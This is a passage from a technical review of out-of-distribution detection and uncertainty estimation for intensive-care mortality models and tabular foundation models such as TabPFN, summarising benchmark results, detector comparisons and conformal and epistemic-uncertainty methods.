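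Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the same kind of test with MIMIC-IV.

| Detector | Trained on eICU | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Plain network, softmax confidence | 0.512 | 0.134 |
| Plain network, nearest-neighbor distance | 0.794 | 0.654 |
| Plain network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.843 | 0.989 |
| ResNet, softmax confidence | 0.636 | 0.195 |
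| ResNet, Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| FT-Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.743 | 0.661 |

This is why they consider far-OOD detection almost solved. But an AUROC of 0.965 still leaves a fair number of false alarms. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar patients, the autoencoder trained on eICU also flagged 17.5 percent of the familiar ones.

It is unclear which differences between the databases the detectors detected. The columns include the number of times staff took each measurement, and hospitals differ in how often they record heart rate or glucose. A detector could separate the databases by these counts alone, even if the patients were equally ill in both.

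In the 2020 study, most networks predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 when trained on either database and tested on the other. This was no worse than their result on patients from the database they were trained on. An alarm for every patient from the other database would therefore have cast doubt on predictions that ranked those patients equally well.

### Patients left out of training

Ulmer and colleagues chose patient groups with help from medical professionals, removed each group from the training data and then tested whether the models were more uncertain about it. Newborns were already absent because the study included only adults. To check that the groups differed from the rest of the patients, they ran a statistical test on every column. For some of the MIMIC-III groups, the table shows the share of columns that differed significantly and the ordinary networks' AUROC for predicting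 death in that group.

| Left-out group | Columns that differ | Mortality AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | about 0.35 |
| Elective admissions | 64% | 0.88 |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 59% | 0.74 |
| Acute and unspecified renal failure | 57% | 0.78 |
| Black patients | 51% | 0.85 |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 |
| Men | 30% | 0.85 |

Newborns were the only group that the models could distinguish from familiar patients. Nearly all the models, including PPCA and the autoencoder, failed on each of the other groups, although the density models failed less badly. On elective admissions, for example, the networks did much worse than chance.

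A warning was most needed for the newborns, because the adult models, with an AUROC of 0.35, tended to give newborns who died a lower risk than newborns who survived.

Some disagreement is hard to see because the outcome is rare. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that when the average predicted risk is close to zero, the variance of the members' predictions must be small too, however much their logits differ. They propose a score that gives more weight to disagreement about rare outcomes. With two classes, it reduces to

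$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the members' average prediction. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02, the score is 0.010 when the average risk is 2 percent and 0.0008 when it is 50 percent. Toure and Stephens report that this score had the highest AUROC in their OOD tests on clinical records and images. They add that the way the ensemble or posterior was built mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

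The benchmark confirms that patient groups left out of training are hard to detect when they come from the same database. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained models on patients over 70 and tested them on younger ones, trained on Caucasian patients and tested on others, and trained on patients first admitted to the cardiac unit and tested on those first admitted to other units.

| Detector | Age, MIMIC-IV | Ethnicity, eICU | First unit, MIMIC-IV |
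|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.794 |
| PPCA | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.751 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.516 | 0.611 | 0.318 |
| Plain network, softmax confidence | 0.524 | 0.471 | 0.660 |
| ResNet, Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.740 |
| FT-Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.776 |

So far, more powerful density models have not done better, although Ulmer and colleagues had hoped they might, especially models designed for tables. A normalizing flow, which learns to transform the data into a normal distribution, had a perfect score when trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV patients, but did much worse than chance on the first-unit test. HI-VAE, an autoencoder built for mixed columns, scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on scaled columns, however large the error.

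The FT-Transformer predicted death best on both databases, but distance scores often worked better for detection on the ResNet.

### Why a different group can look familiar

Every detector can miss a group that differs in 64 percent of its columns, largely because the statistical test picks up very small differences in large samples. MIMIC-III has 2,840 elective stays and 18,299 emergency or urgent ones, so a difference in averages of about 0.05 standard deviations is enough to be significant at the 1 percent level that Ulmer and colleagues used. A difference of that size in a single column gives an AUROC of 0.51.

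A calculation with 588 independent, normally distributed columns shows how such differences add up. The score is the squared distance from the training average.

| Change in the unfamiliar rows | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|
| 379 columns (64%) shift by 0.05 standard deviations | 0.51 |
| One column shifts by 3 | 0.57 |
| 411 columns (70%) shift by 0.5 | 0.97 |
| One column shifts by 100 | 1.00 |

Real columns are strongly correlated, so the exact figures would differ, but the experiments show the same pattern. Distance checks catch gross errors in one column and moderate changes in many. They miss small changes in many columns, and they miss a clear change in one column because random variation in the other 587 hides it. In the benchmark's age test, a rule that flags everyone under 70 would have separated the groups perfectly, while the best of the 24 detectors reached 0.57.

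In the first row of the table, a detector given the direction in which each column shifts could reach an AUROC of 0.75 by adding up the columns with the right signs. A detector trained only on familiar patients doesn't have that information. Li and colleagues found the same limitation with photographs. When they restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but those directions made detection worse on other sets.

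A model may predict well for a new group whose data resemble the training data, so failing to flag that group is not always a fault. For example, the networks had trained only on emergency and urgent admissions, yet they ranked elective patients by risk more accurately than they ranked patients in general.

Emergency patients are the opposite case and serve as Ulmer and colleagues' main warning. The models hardly detected that the group was unfamiliar, and they predicted its deaths relatively poorly. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a hospital would notice this only after treating several such patients. However, only 3.4 percent of elective patients died, so a model trained without emergency patients had fewer than a hundred deaths to learn from. Some of its poor performance may come from this small number of deaths rather than from the patients being unfamiliar.

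Meijerink and colleagues reported better results for the same group. Their ensembles were noticeably more uncertain about emergency admissions and less uncertain about elective ones. In most groups, uncertainty was similarly higher where the model predicted worse. Their autoencoder scored above 0.5 on every group and did much better than the ensembles on sex, ethnicity and type of admission, though not on new diagnoses. The two studies used different columns, and Meijerink and colleagues gave extra weight to deaths during training, which moves predictions closer to 0.5 for sicker patients. Neither study tested which of these differences led to the different results.

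### Does disagreement add to the predicted risk?

An ensemble's members usually disagree more about patients with an intermediate predicted risk, so their disagreement can seem informative even when it adds nothing to the predicted risk. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) tried to separate disagreement from predicted risk in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*.

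The researchers trained transformers to predict death using hourly data from the same MIMIC-III group. One model had two Bayesian layers, and the other was an ensemble of 33 transformers. Both predicted well, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.868. The researchers then discarded the half of the patients with the most uncertain predictions and measured the change in AUROC for the rest.

To isolate disagreement, they also sorted patients into bins by predicted risk and ranked them by uncertainty within each bin. Discarding the most uncertain half of each bin then removes the same proportion of patients at every level of risk.

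| Score used to discard patients | Ensemble | Bayesian layers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Mutual information, within bins | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Variance of the logits | −0.056 | −0.092 |
| Variance of the logits, within bins | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Most of the benefit of mutual information disappeared within the bins. Logit variance, by contrast, was highest for patients with extreme predictions, so discarding the patients with the highest variance removed the easiest cases first.

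Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that both methods badly underestimate epistemic uncertainty and can't reliably recognize OOD patients. The table supports a narrower claim, that mutual information is a poor way to find errors among in-distribution patients. This fits the experiments of Malinin and colleagues with boosted trees. The table includes no OOD patients, and even a perfect Bayesian model might show no gain within bins. If its averaged probabilities are right, one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent will die, whether or not the sampled models agree about them. Removing the patients with the most disagreement would then not improve the ranking.

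The claim about unfamiliar patients rests on a small demonstration and an argument. Lindenmeyer and colleagues trained a network on clusters of points whose target value alternated between 1 and −1, and removed some clusters during training. The network soon stopped fitting the removed clusters, and its predictions became straight lines between the remaining ones. Members of an ensemble tend to agree in such a gap because the data fix the line at both ends, whereas beyond the edge of the data, small differences in slope can grow into disagreement.

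They consider gaps in the training data, where a patient has realistic measurements in a combination that the data lack, more important in medicine than impossible values. The patient with two contradictory blood pressures is an example. A Mahalanobis distance on the columns detects this patient because it accounts for the correlation between them. Lindenmeyer and colleagues likewise recommend methods that inherently measure distance from the training data.

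### Doubtful labels and unusual rows

Li and colleagues think the failures have a deeper cause than bad approximations. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right, while OOD detection concerns where the input came from, so a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. They showed this with ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and so have more than one defensible label. Uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In intensive-care data, the adult with an even chance of survival is likewise a familiar input with an uncertain label.

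They also criticize the distance checks. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in the network's hidden layer detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, because the features that distinguish cats from vehicles hardly distinguish cats from dogs. Similarly, if a mortality model has learned to ignore a column, an error in that column may not show up in its hidden layer. Checking the original columns avoids this weakness.

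Density models have a different one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a row is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\times\text{a constant}$$

A density check estimates only the density of familiar rows, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so it treats unfamiliar rows as equally likely everywhere. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, such as a lab value. Familiar patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar patients one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring patients by the exact density of the familiar group gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating higher values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, although this score corresponds to a very poor model of the familiar patients. However, it would miss an unfamiliar group with low values, and a hospital doesn't know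 in advance whether unfamiliar patients will have high or low values.

The opposing view is that a warning about novelty has little value if the novelty is harmless. Meijerink and colleagues argue that overconfidence about an unfamiliar group may not matter if the model generalizes well to it. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* makes the related objection that checks based only on the inputs can't distinguish a departure in a column that matters for the prediction from a departure in one that doesn't.

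Novelty checks can also discard good predictions. When Meijerink and colleagues used the autoencoder to decide which patients to exclude, the network's AUROC for the rest fell slightly, probably because extremely sick patients are rare enough to look unusual but their outcome is easy to predict. Excluding patients by the ensemble's entropy raised the AUROC only when training gave extra weight to deaths. Without that weighting, nearly all the patients with the most certain predictions were predicted to survive, and the AUROC fell.

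Li and colleagues accept part of this. They note that many users would rather have a model that handles a mild shift than one that only detects it, and that the two aims can conflict. Training an image network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy on mildly altered images by more than ten percentage points.

Ignoring harmless novelty is a problem because nobody can confirm that it is harmless until outcomes are known. The evidence for harmlessness is also limited, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Emergency and urgent patients died more than four times as often as elective patients, so a model trained on emergency and urgent cases could rank elective patients very well and still overstate the risk of every one.

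Meijerink and colleagues therefore distinguish two uses. When the model must assign one of two labels but may abstain, the ensemble's uncertainty is more useful. When doctors act on the risk itself, a predicted 50% risk of death is a valid answer, and they need to know whether the training data included similar patients. The researchers prefer the autoencoder for that purpose.

They also defend a confident prediction for an impossible value, arguing that if risk rises with body temperature, a model can reasonably assign an extreme risk at 100 °C. That would be reasonable if the patient really had that temperature. In a hospital, it is more likely that someone entered 100 °F in a Celsius column and the patient has a mild fever of 37.8 °C.

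## Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained on a very large number of other tables before it is applied to the user's own, whereas the networks, forests and ensembles described so far learn from a single table. The user supplies labeled rows, called the context, and the rows to predict, called queries. TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and TabFM all work this way.

TabPFN outputs a single softmax, as an ordinary network does, but this output is designed to approximate a Bayesian prediction. If the approximation were good, the output would average over every explanation that fits the data, as an ensemble is meant to do.

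### Pretraining on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a design introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Pretraining repeats four steps:

1. Draw a rule φ from a prior distribution over ways of generating data.
2. Use the rule to generate a synthetic table with labels.
3. Divide the rows at random into context and queries, and hide the queries' labels.
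4. Let the network predict the hidden labels from the context, and adjust its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, show why this leads toward a Bayesian prediction. If *D* is the context, *x* a query and $q_\theta$ the network's prediction, the average loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=C+\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]$$

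The constant *C* doesn't depend on the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $q_\theta$ equals *p*. The best possible network therefore outputs *p*, which is the exact Bayesian prediction under the prior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid x,D)\,d\varphi$$

This integral averages over the rules that could have generated the table, rather than over a network's weights as in a Bayesian neural network. It does not have to be computed for each new table. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) explains that the fixed network takes the new training set and the test rows and returns its predictions in a single forward pass.

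TabPFN's prior consists mainly of random causal models, in which columns influence one another, and random neural networks. Later versions also include tables with missing values, outliers and useless columns. TabPFN's attention connects each query to the context rows but not to other queries. The order of the context rows doesn't affect the result, which suits tables.

### One output for both kinds of uncertainty

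A coin-flip example shows what the output leaves out. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on sequences of coin flips, with a uniform prior on each coin's probability of heads. The exact Bayesian prediction after *k* flips with *s* heads is (*s* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which is Grefsrud and colleagues' formula with α = 1.

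Under a uniform prior, the predicted risk of death is 2/3 after one patient who died, and also 2/3 after 298 patients of whom 199 died. The posterior standard deviation of the true risk falls from 0.24 to 0.03, so a doctor should trust the second prediction far more. But an ideal PFN would output 2/3 in both cases. Fortini and colleagues therefore object to the common claim that these models provide uncertainty estimates directly. The claim holds only for total uncertainty, which was usually the weaker signal for detecting unusual rows in the tests on boosted trees.

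The output also depends on the synthetic prior, which the user can't choose. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes at predicting numerical outcomes on six mathematical functions and two real data sets. They scored each 95 percent prediction interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the outcome, so lower scores are better. The table gives medians over 20 training sets, with very little noise added to its four functions.

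| Task | Training rows | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Weight | 400 | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
| Buckling | 40 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Elevators (real data) | 720 | 1.685 | 1.327 |
| Pumadyn (real data) | 1,280 | 0.950 | 1.137 |

Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was consistently better. On Wing Weight, TabPFN's intervals almost always contained the target value, but they were about four times as wide as the noise required. On Buckling with 40 rows, the Gaussian process's intervals were far too narrow, while TabPFN's were wide enough.

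A Gaussian process has a prior too, but its user can change it. Johnson and colleagues greatly improved the Gaussian process's results on Rosenbrock by switching to another standard formula for how similar nearby outputs should be, but adjusting TabPFN's settings brought no meaningful improvement. They also point out that a Gaussian process separates noise from uncertainty about the function, whereas TabPFN doesn't. They didn't test inputs from a different distribution.

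Pretraining includes few queries that are very unlike their context, because each synthetic table's queries come from the same source as its context. The loss therefore hardly constrains predictions for such queries. If a nurse types 20 where every context row has a value between 0 and 3, the Bayesian argument does not establish that TabPFN's output is close to the exact prediction.

### Confidence far from the context

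Wu and colleagues analyzed a simplified model of how confidence might behave there. In this model, each context row votes for its own class, and nearby rows count more:

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\frac{\alpha\pi_y+\sum_i\beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)\,\mathbf 1[y_i=y]}{\alpha+\sum_i\beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)}$$

Here *C* is the context, $\pi_y$ is the prior probability of class *y*, and α is the strength of the prior. The kernel β converts distance into a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks toward zero for distant rows.

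Suppose the context holds 100 patients who all survived and are the same distance δ from the query. Let α be 1 and $\beta(\delta)=e^{-\delta^2}$, and assume the two classes have equal prior probability.

| Distance to the context | Weight of each row | Predicted chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.51 |

In the kernel model, the context rows' votes shrink to zero far from the context, leaving a prediction that depends only on the prior. Wu and colleagues prove that the model's confidence can't exceed a limit that falls to the largest prior class probability as the nearest context row gets farther away. A ReLU network instead becomes nearly certain far from its training data. A mistyped value that moves a row far from the context would therefore lower the kernel model's confidence, at least when the prior doesn't strongly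 favor one class.

In some experiments, TabPFN becomes less confident far from the data. Fortini and colleagues found that its predictions there returned to maximum entropy on two artificial data sets, interlocking crescents and spirals. Wu and colleagues found that on one data set, cardiotocography, TabPFN's confidence in its correct predictions fell more steeply with distance than that of boosted trees or an ordinary neural network.

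On three other tables, consumer, covertype and dementia, the relation reversed, and rows far from the context received higher confidence. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.23 for detecting an unknown class on these tables, so it was usually higher for the unknown class than for the known ones. Nearest-neighbor distance reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on consumer and dementia, so their columns contained information about the unknown class that softmax confidence didn't reflect. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict labels may not retain the features in which an unknown class differs. The kernel model may therefore explain the results on some tables, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

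### New entities and unknown classes

The same study tested these models on new entities, such as people, sellers or time periods absent from the context. Wu and colleagues assembled 14 tables and removed a small class from each context to serve as the unknown class. All the test rows came from new entities, but only the unknown class counted as OOD, whereas the intensive-care studies also counted a new patient group as OOD.

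The comparison covered 17 detectors and used TabPFN v2 wherever a detector needed a foundation model. The table gives the AUROC for five of them. The second column gives the AUROC when the known-class rows come from a random split, so their entities also appear in the context.

| Detector | New entities | Random split | Worst table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.566 | 0.676 | 0.131 |
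| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.742 | 0.786 | 0.485 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside TabPFN | 0.736 | 0.856 | 0.506 |
| TabPFN adapted to find outliers | 0.749 | not given | 0.341 |
| Wu and colleagues' combined method | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.488 |

Softmax confidence had the lowest average of all 17 detectors. The random split overstated its performance, which fell with new entities, and the performance of the distance inside TabPFN fell even more. Distances don't account for class, so a person unlike anyone in the context is flagged as an outlier even if the person's class is familiar.

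The combined method uses the fact that changing a foundation model's context requires no retraining. It removes one group of entities from the context, scores their rows against the remaining context, and repeats this for the other groups. The results show how known-class rows from new entities typically score. The method then rescales three distances and the confidence against these results, and gives less weight to a distance that systematically ranks new entities above or below familiar ones. The final score is

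$$s(x)=\frac{v(x)+a\,u(x)}{1+a}$$

where *v* combines the distances, *u* is the rescaled confidence turned around so that high values mean OOD, and *a* is the share of removed rows that still get a confidence above 0.9. If *a* is 0.25, the confidence contributes a fifth of the weight. Leaving confidence out altogether lowered the average AUROC by 0.033, so it does add something to the distances.

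The method had the best average but was the best detector on only four of the 14 tables. Its advantage over the adapted TabPFN wasn't statistically significant. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the unknown-class rows, it also flagged half of the known-class rows on average. It requires a column that identifies the entities, and its theory assumes that new entities resemble those in the context. For example, a hospital could use it to prepare for new adult patients, but removing some adults from the context wouldn't show how newborns would score.

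The AUROC of softmax confidence fell less on new entities for models trained on each table than for foundation models. It fell by 0.085 to 0.092 for the three foundation models compared, TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. It fell by 0.051 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and by 0.021 for TabM, an ensemble of networks that share most of their weights. This fits the idea that a foundation model's confidence partly measures familiarity with the context. But the largest drop on a single table was 0.377 and the next largest was 0.102, so one table accounts for much of the average drop. These figures are also only changes in AUROC, so they don't show that CatBoost or TabM detected unknown classes better.

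Lower confidence for new entities is a fault only if the model stays accurate on them. Avati and colleagues applied this standard to hospital records, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies a similar one to TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2. It sorts shifts in 14 data sets by their effect on accuracy, from benign to catastrophic, and compares detectors by how many cases they catch at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Other work, such as *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), measures how well these models predict under shift.

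### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns any classifier's probabilities into a set of possible labels. The user sets aside labeled calibration rows and gives each one a score of 1 minus the predicted probability of its true label. For 90 percent coverage with 99 calibration rows, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new row contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

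Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included in the set. A patient with a 20 percent risk of death gets the set {survival}, and a patient with a 40 percent risk gets both labels. If the new patients and the calibration patients come from the same distribution, the sets contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time on average. This guarantee doesn't cover newborns if all the calibration patients are adults.

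Average coverage of 90 percent can hide unreliable predictions. Suppose a quarter of the patients get a single label, which is right 60 percent of the time, and the rest get larger sets that always include the correct label. Overall coverage is 90 percent, but the predictions that look most certain are the least reliable. Size-stratified coverage reveals this because it is the lowest coverage at any set size, which is 60 percent here.

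*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for 11 models on 112 small and medium data sets, with a target coverage of 90 percent. The table shows six of the models. AUC here is the area under the curve for predicting the label, not for detecting strange rows.

| Model | AUC | Size-stratified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.815 | 0.637 |
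| Logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.864 | 0.544 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.833 | 0.508 |
| PFN-v2 (TabPFN v2) | 0.889 | 0.496 |
| TabICL | 0.890 | 0.494 |

The paper concludes that foundation models predict best but that their uncertainty estimates are less trustworthy than those of boosted trees. The averages suggest the same. The four foundation models scored between 0.494 and 0.517, and the three boosted-tree models between 0.532 and 0.544.

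However, the gap between PFN-v2 and LightGBM is 0.048, while each model's reported standard deviation across data sets is about 0.07. Every model ran on the same data sets, so a small gap could still be consistent across them, but the paper doesn't report how the gap varied. The multilayer perceptron scored about as low as the foundation models, so the weakness isn't specific to them. Nearest neighbors had the best coverage score but the worst AUC.

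The score itself may also penalize accuracy. If a two-class model is right for more than 90 percent of rows, the threshold for 90 percent coverage will usually exclude labels with a probability near 0.5. An uncertain row then gets an empty set, which can't contain the true label, so coverage for empty sets is zero. The paper's formula takes the minimum coverage over all set sizes and doesn't exclude empty sets. If the calculation included them, part of the trade-off between accuracy and reliability would come from the score's definition.

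Results on 20 synthetic data sets with heavy noise and poorly separated classes support the paper's conclusion better. Boosted trees scored 0.840 on these data sets and foundation models scored 0.614, a gap much larger than the reported variation. De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore recommend boosted trees for noisy data. The benchmark did not include random forests. It also had no shifted data, so it measures how reliable predictions are for rows similar to the training data.

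### Attempts to recover epistemic uncertainty

Repeatedly retraining a foundation model to build an ensemble is rarely practical. Several methods instead keep the network fixed and change its context or output.

Fortini and colleagues measure how much a prediction moves as the context grows. Let $g_k$ be TabPFN's predicted risk for a patient when the context contains only the first *k* rows. With *n* rows in total, and under an assumption about how fast the predictions settle, the epistemic variance is approximately

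$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\,(g_k-g_{k-1})^2$$

In the coin-flip example, the *k*th observation moves the prediction roughly 1/*k* of the way toward the outcome, and the factor $k^2$ compensates for the shrinking steps. For the 298 patients, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, which matches the exact answer.

Fortini and colleagues tested the method with TabPFN on synthetic data with ten columns. With 1,000 context rows, their 95 percent bands for the true probability reached or exceeded the intended coverage. With 200 rows, bands meant to cover several test points at once did so only 48 percent of the time in the worst case. The theory requires conditions on the updates that they didn't check for TabPFN.

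The method has a more basic problem with OOD detection. On the crescents and spirals, TabPFN's prediction far from the data had maximum entropy, but the method reported low epistemic uncertainty and classified nearly all of the entropy as aleatoric. A possible explanation from the kernel model is that distant context rows have almost no weight, so adding them doesn't move the prediction and all the updates are close to zero. For example, adding adult records would barely change a prediction for a newborn, so the method would report low epistemic uncertainty. In such regions, total uncertainty flags the unfamiliar input and the epistemic score doesn't, which is the reverse of the usual result for ensembles. Fortini and colleagues suggest this could be useful in design searches that should stay close to known examples.

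*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty by simulating future data. Its method, a martingale posterior, copies the features of a randomly chosen existing row, draws an outcome from TabPFN's predicted distribution, and adds the new row to the context. After 500 such steps, it fits a simple regression to the enlarged table. Repeating the process many times gives different regression coefficients, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

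A coherent Bayesian forecast has the martingale property, meaning its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. Earlier studies found that TabPFN violates this property. Ng and colleagues argue that the method can work anyway, and they recommend checking whether the simulated coefficients stabilize. They tested it in 30 settings, 19 based on real data, by measuring how often 95 percent regions contained the true coefficients of a linear or logistic regression. Coverage was between 0.87 and 1.00 on the real data but fell to 0.78 on one synthetic classification task.

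These regions describe an overall relationship, such as the link between age and mortality, not the prediction for one patient. Because every simulated row reuses existing feature values, the simulated data does not include inputs missing from the original data, such as newborns or values with misplaced decimal points.

TabCUQ, the method of Shi and colleagues, addresses errors that disagreement between predictions can't reveal on its own. A prediction can vary with the sample of context rows, and it can also be wrong on average over all such samples. In one example, they estimated the effect of a job-training program on earnings from before the program began, so the true effect was zero. TabPFN's estimates from twenty different contexts ranged from −676 to 952 dollars.

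TabCUQ keeps the context's features and alters its outcomes. It predicts each outcome from the other rows, randomly flips the sign of the prediction error, and gives the altered table to the foundation model. After *B* repetitions, the 95 percent interval for the average outcome at *x* extends on each side of the original estimate by

$$1.96\,\hat s(x)+\max_b\big|\hat\mu_b(x)-\hat\mu(x)\big|$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the original estimate, $\hat\mu_b(x)$ is the estimate from altered table *b*, and $\hat s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the altered estimates. The second term is a margin for systematic error.

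Shi and colleagues tested TabCUQ in simulations and on seven real tasks of predicting numbers or treatment effects. The true averages for the real tasks were unknown, so they used reference values from models trained on much larger samples. On these tasks, intervals without the margin covered the reference values 61 to 84 percent of the time, and intervals with it covered them 97 to 100 percent of the time. The intervals with the margin were about twice as wide as intervals based on the true bias and variance.

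The test that came closest to an unfamiliar input used a simulated query three standard deviations from the average, where the outcome followed a parabola. TabPFN's average error there was 1.25, and the margin raised coverage from 68 to 94 percent. The margin is based on small changes to familiar outcomes, so it offers no guarantee for a value as extreme as one caused by a misplaced decimal point.

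*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) leaves the context unchanged and adjusts the logits. Its method predicts a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions, and describes it by an interval for each class's probability. The method adds the same constant to one class's logit for every row and finds how far that constant can move before the likelihood of the training labels falls below a chosen fraction of its original value. Shaker and Hüllermeier used this idea, called relative likelihood, within the leaves of a forest, and this method applies it to a whole network.

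Because the permitted shift is the same for every row, a new row's interval depends only on its logits. Suppose the logit for death can move by 0.5 in either direction. A patient with a logit of 0 gets an interval from 0.38 to 0.62, and a patient with a logit of 2 gets one from 0.82 to 0.92. If a mistyped value produced a logit of 29, the whole interval would lie within 10⁻¹² of 1. The intervals can reflect how precisely the training labels determine the overall level of risk, but they contain no information about whether a row is unusual beyond what is in its logits.

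Hofman and colleagues applied the method to TabPFN on tables with more than two classes. The sets were small and often contained the reference distribution, which was partly artificial. They also used the method to choose which rows to label next and compared this with choosing at random. In their out-of-distribution test, which used an image network, ensembles scored slightly higher but required much more training.

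None of these four studies measured an OOD AUROC for TabPFN. In *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026) instead used the PFN recipe to build a density check. They pretrained a transformer on synthetic distributions with known densities. It takes an unlabeled table as context and estimates a new row's log density up to an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of rows. Training rewards accurate values where data are dense and, elsewhere, mostly the correct ordering of rows. They report that it competes with the strongest specialized OOD detectors without any fitting to the new table. But the synthetic tables had only 2 to 50 columns, while Ulmer and colleagues used 588 for each intensive-care patient.
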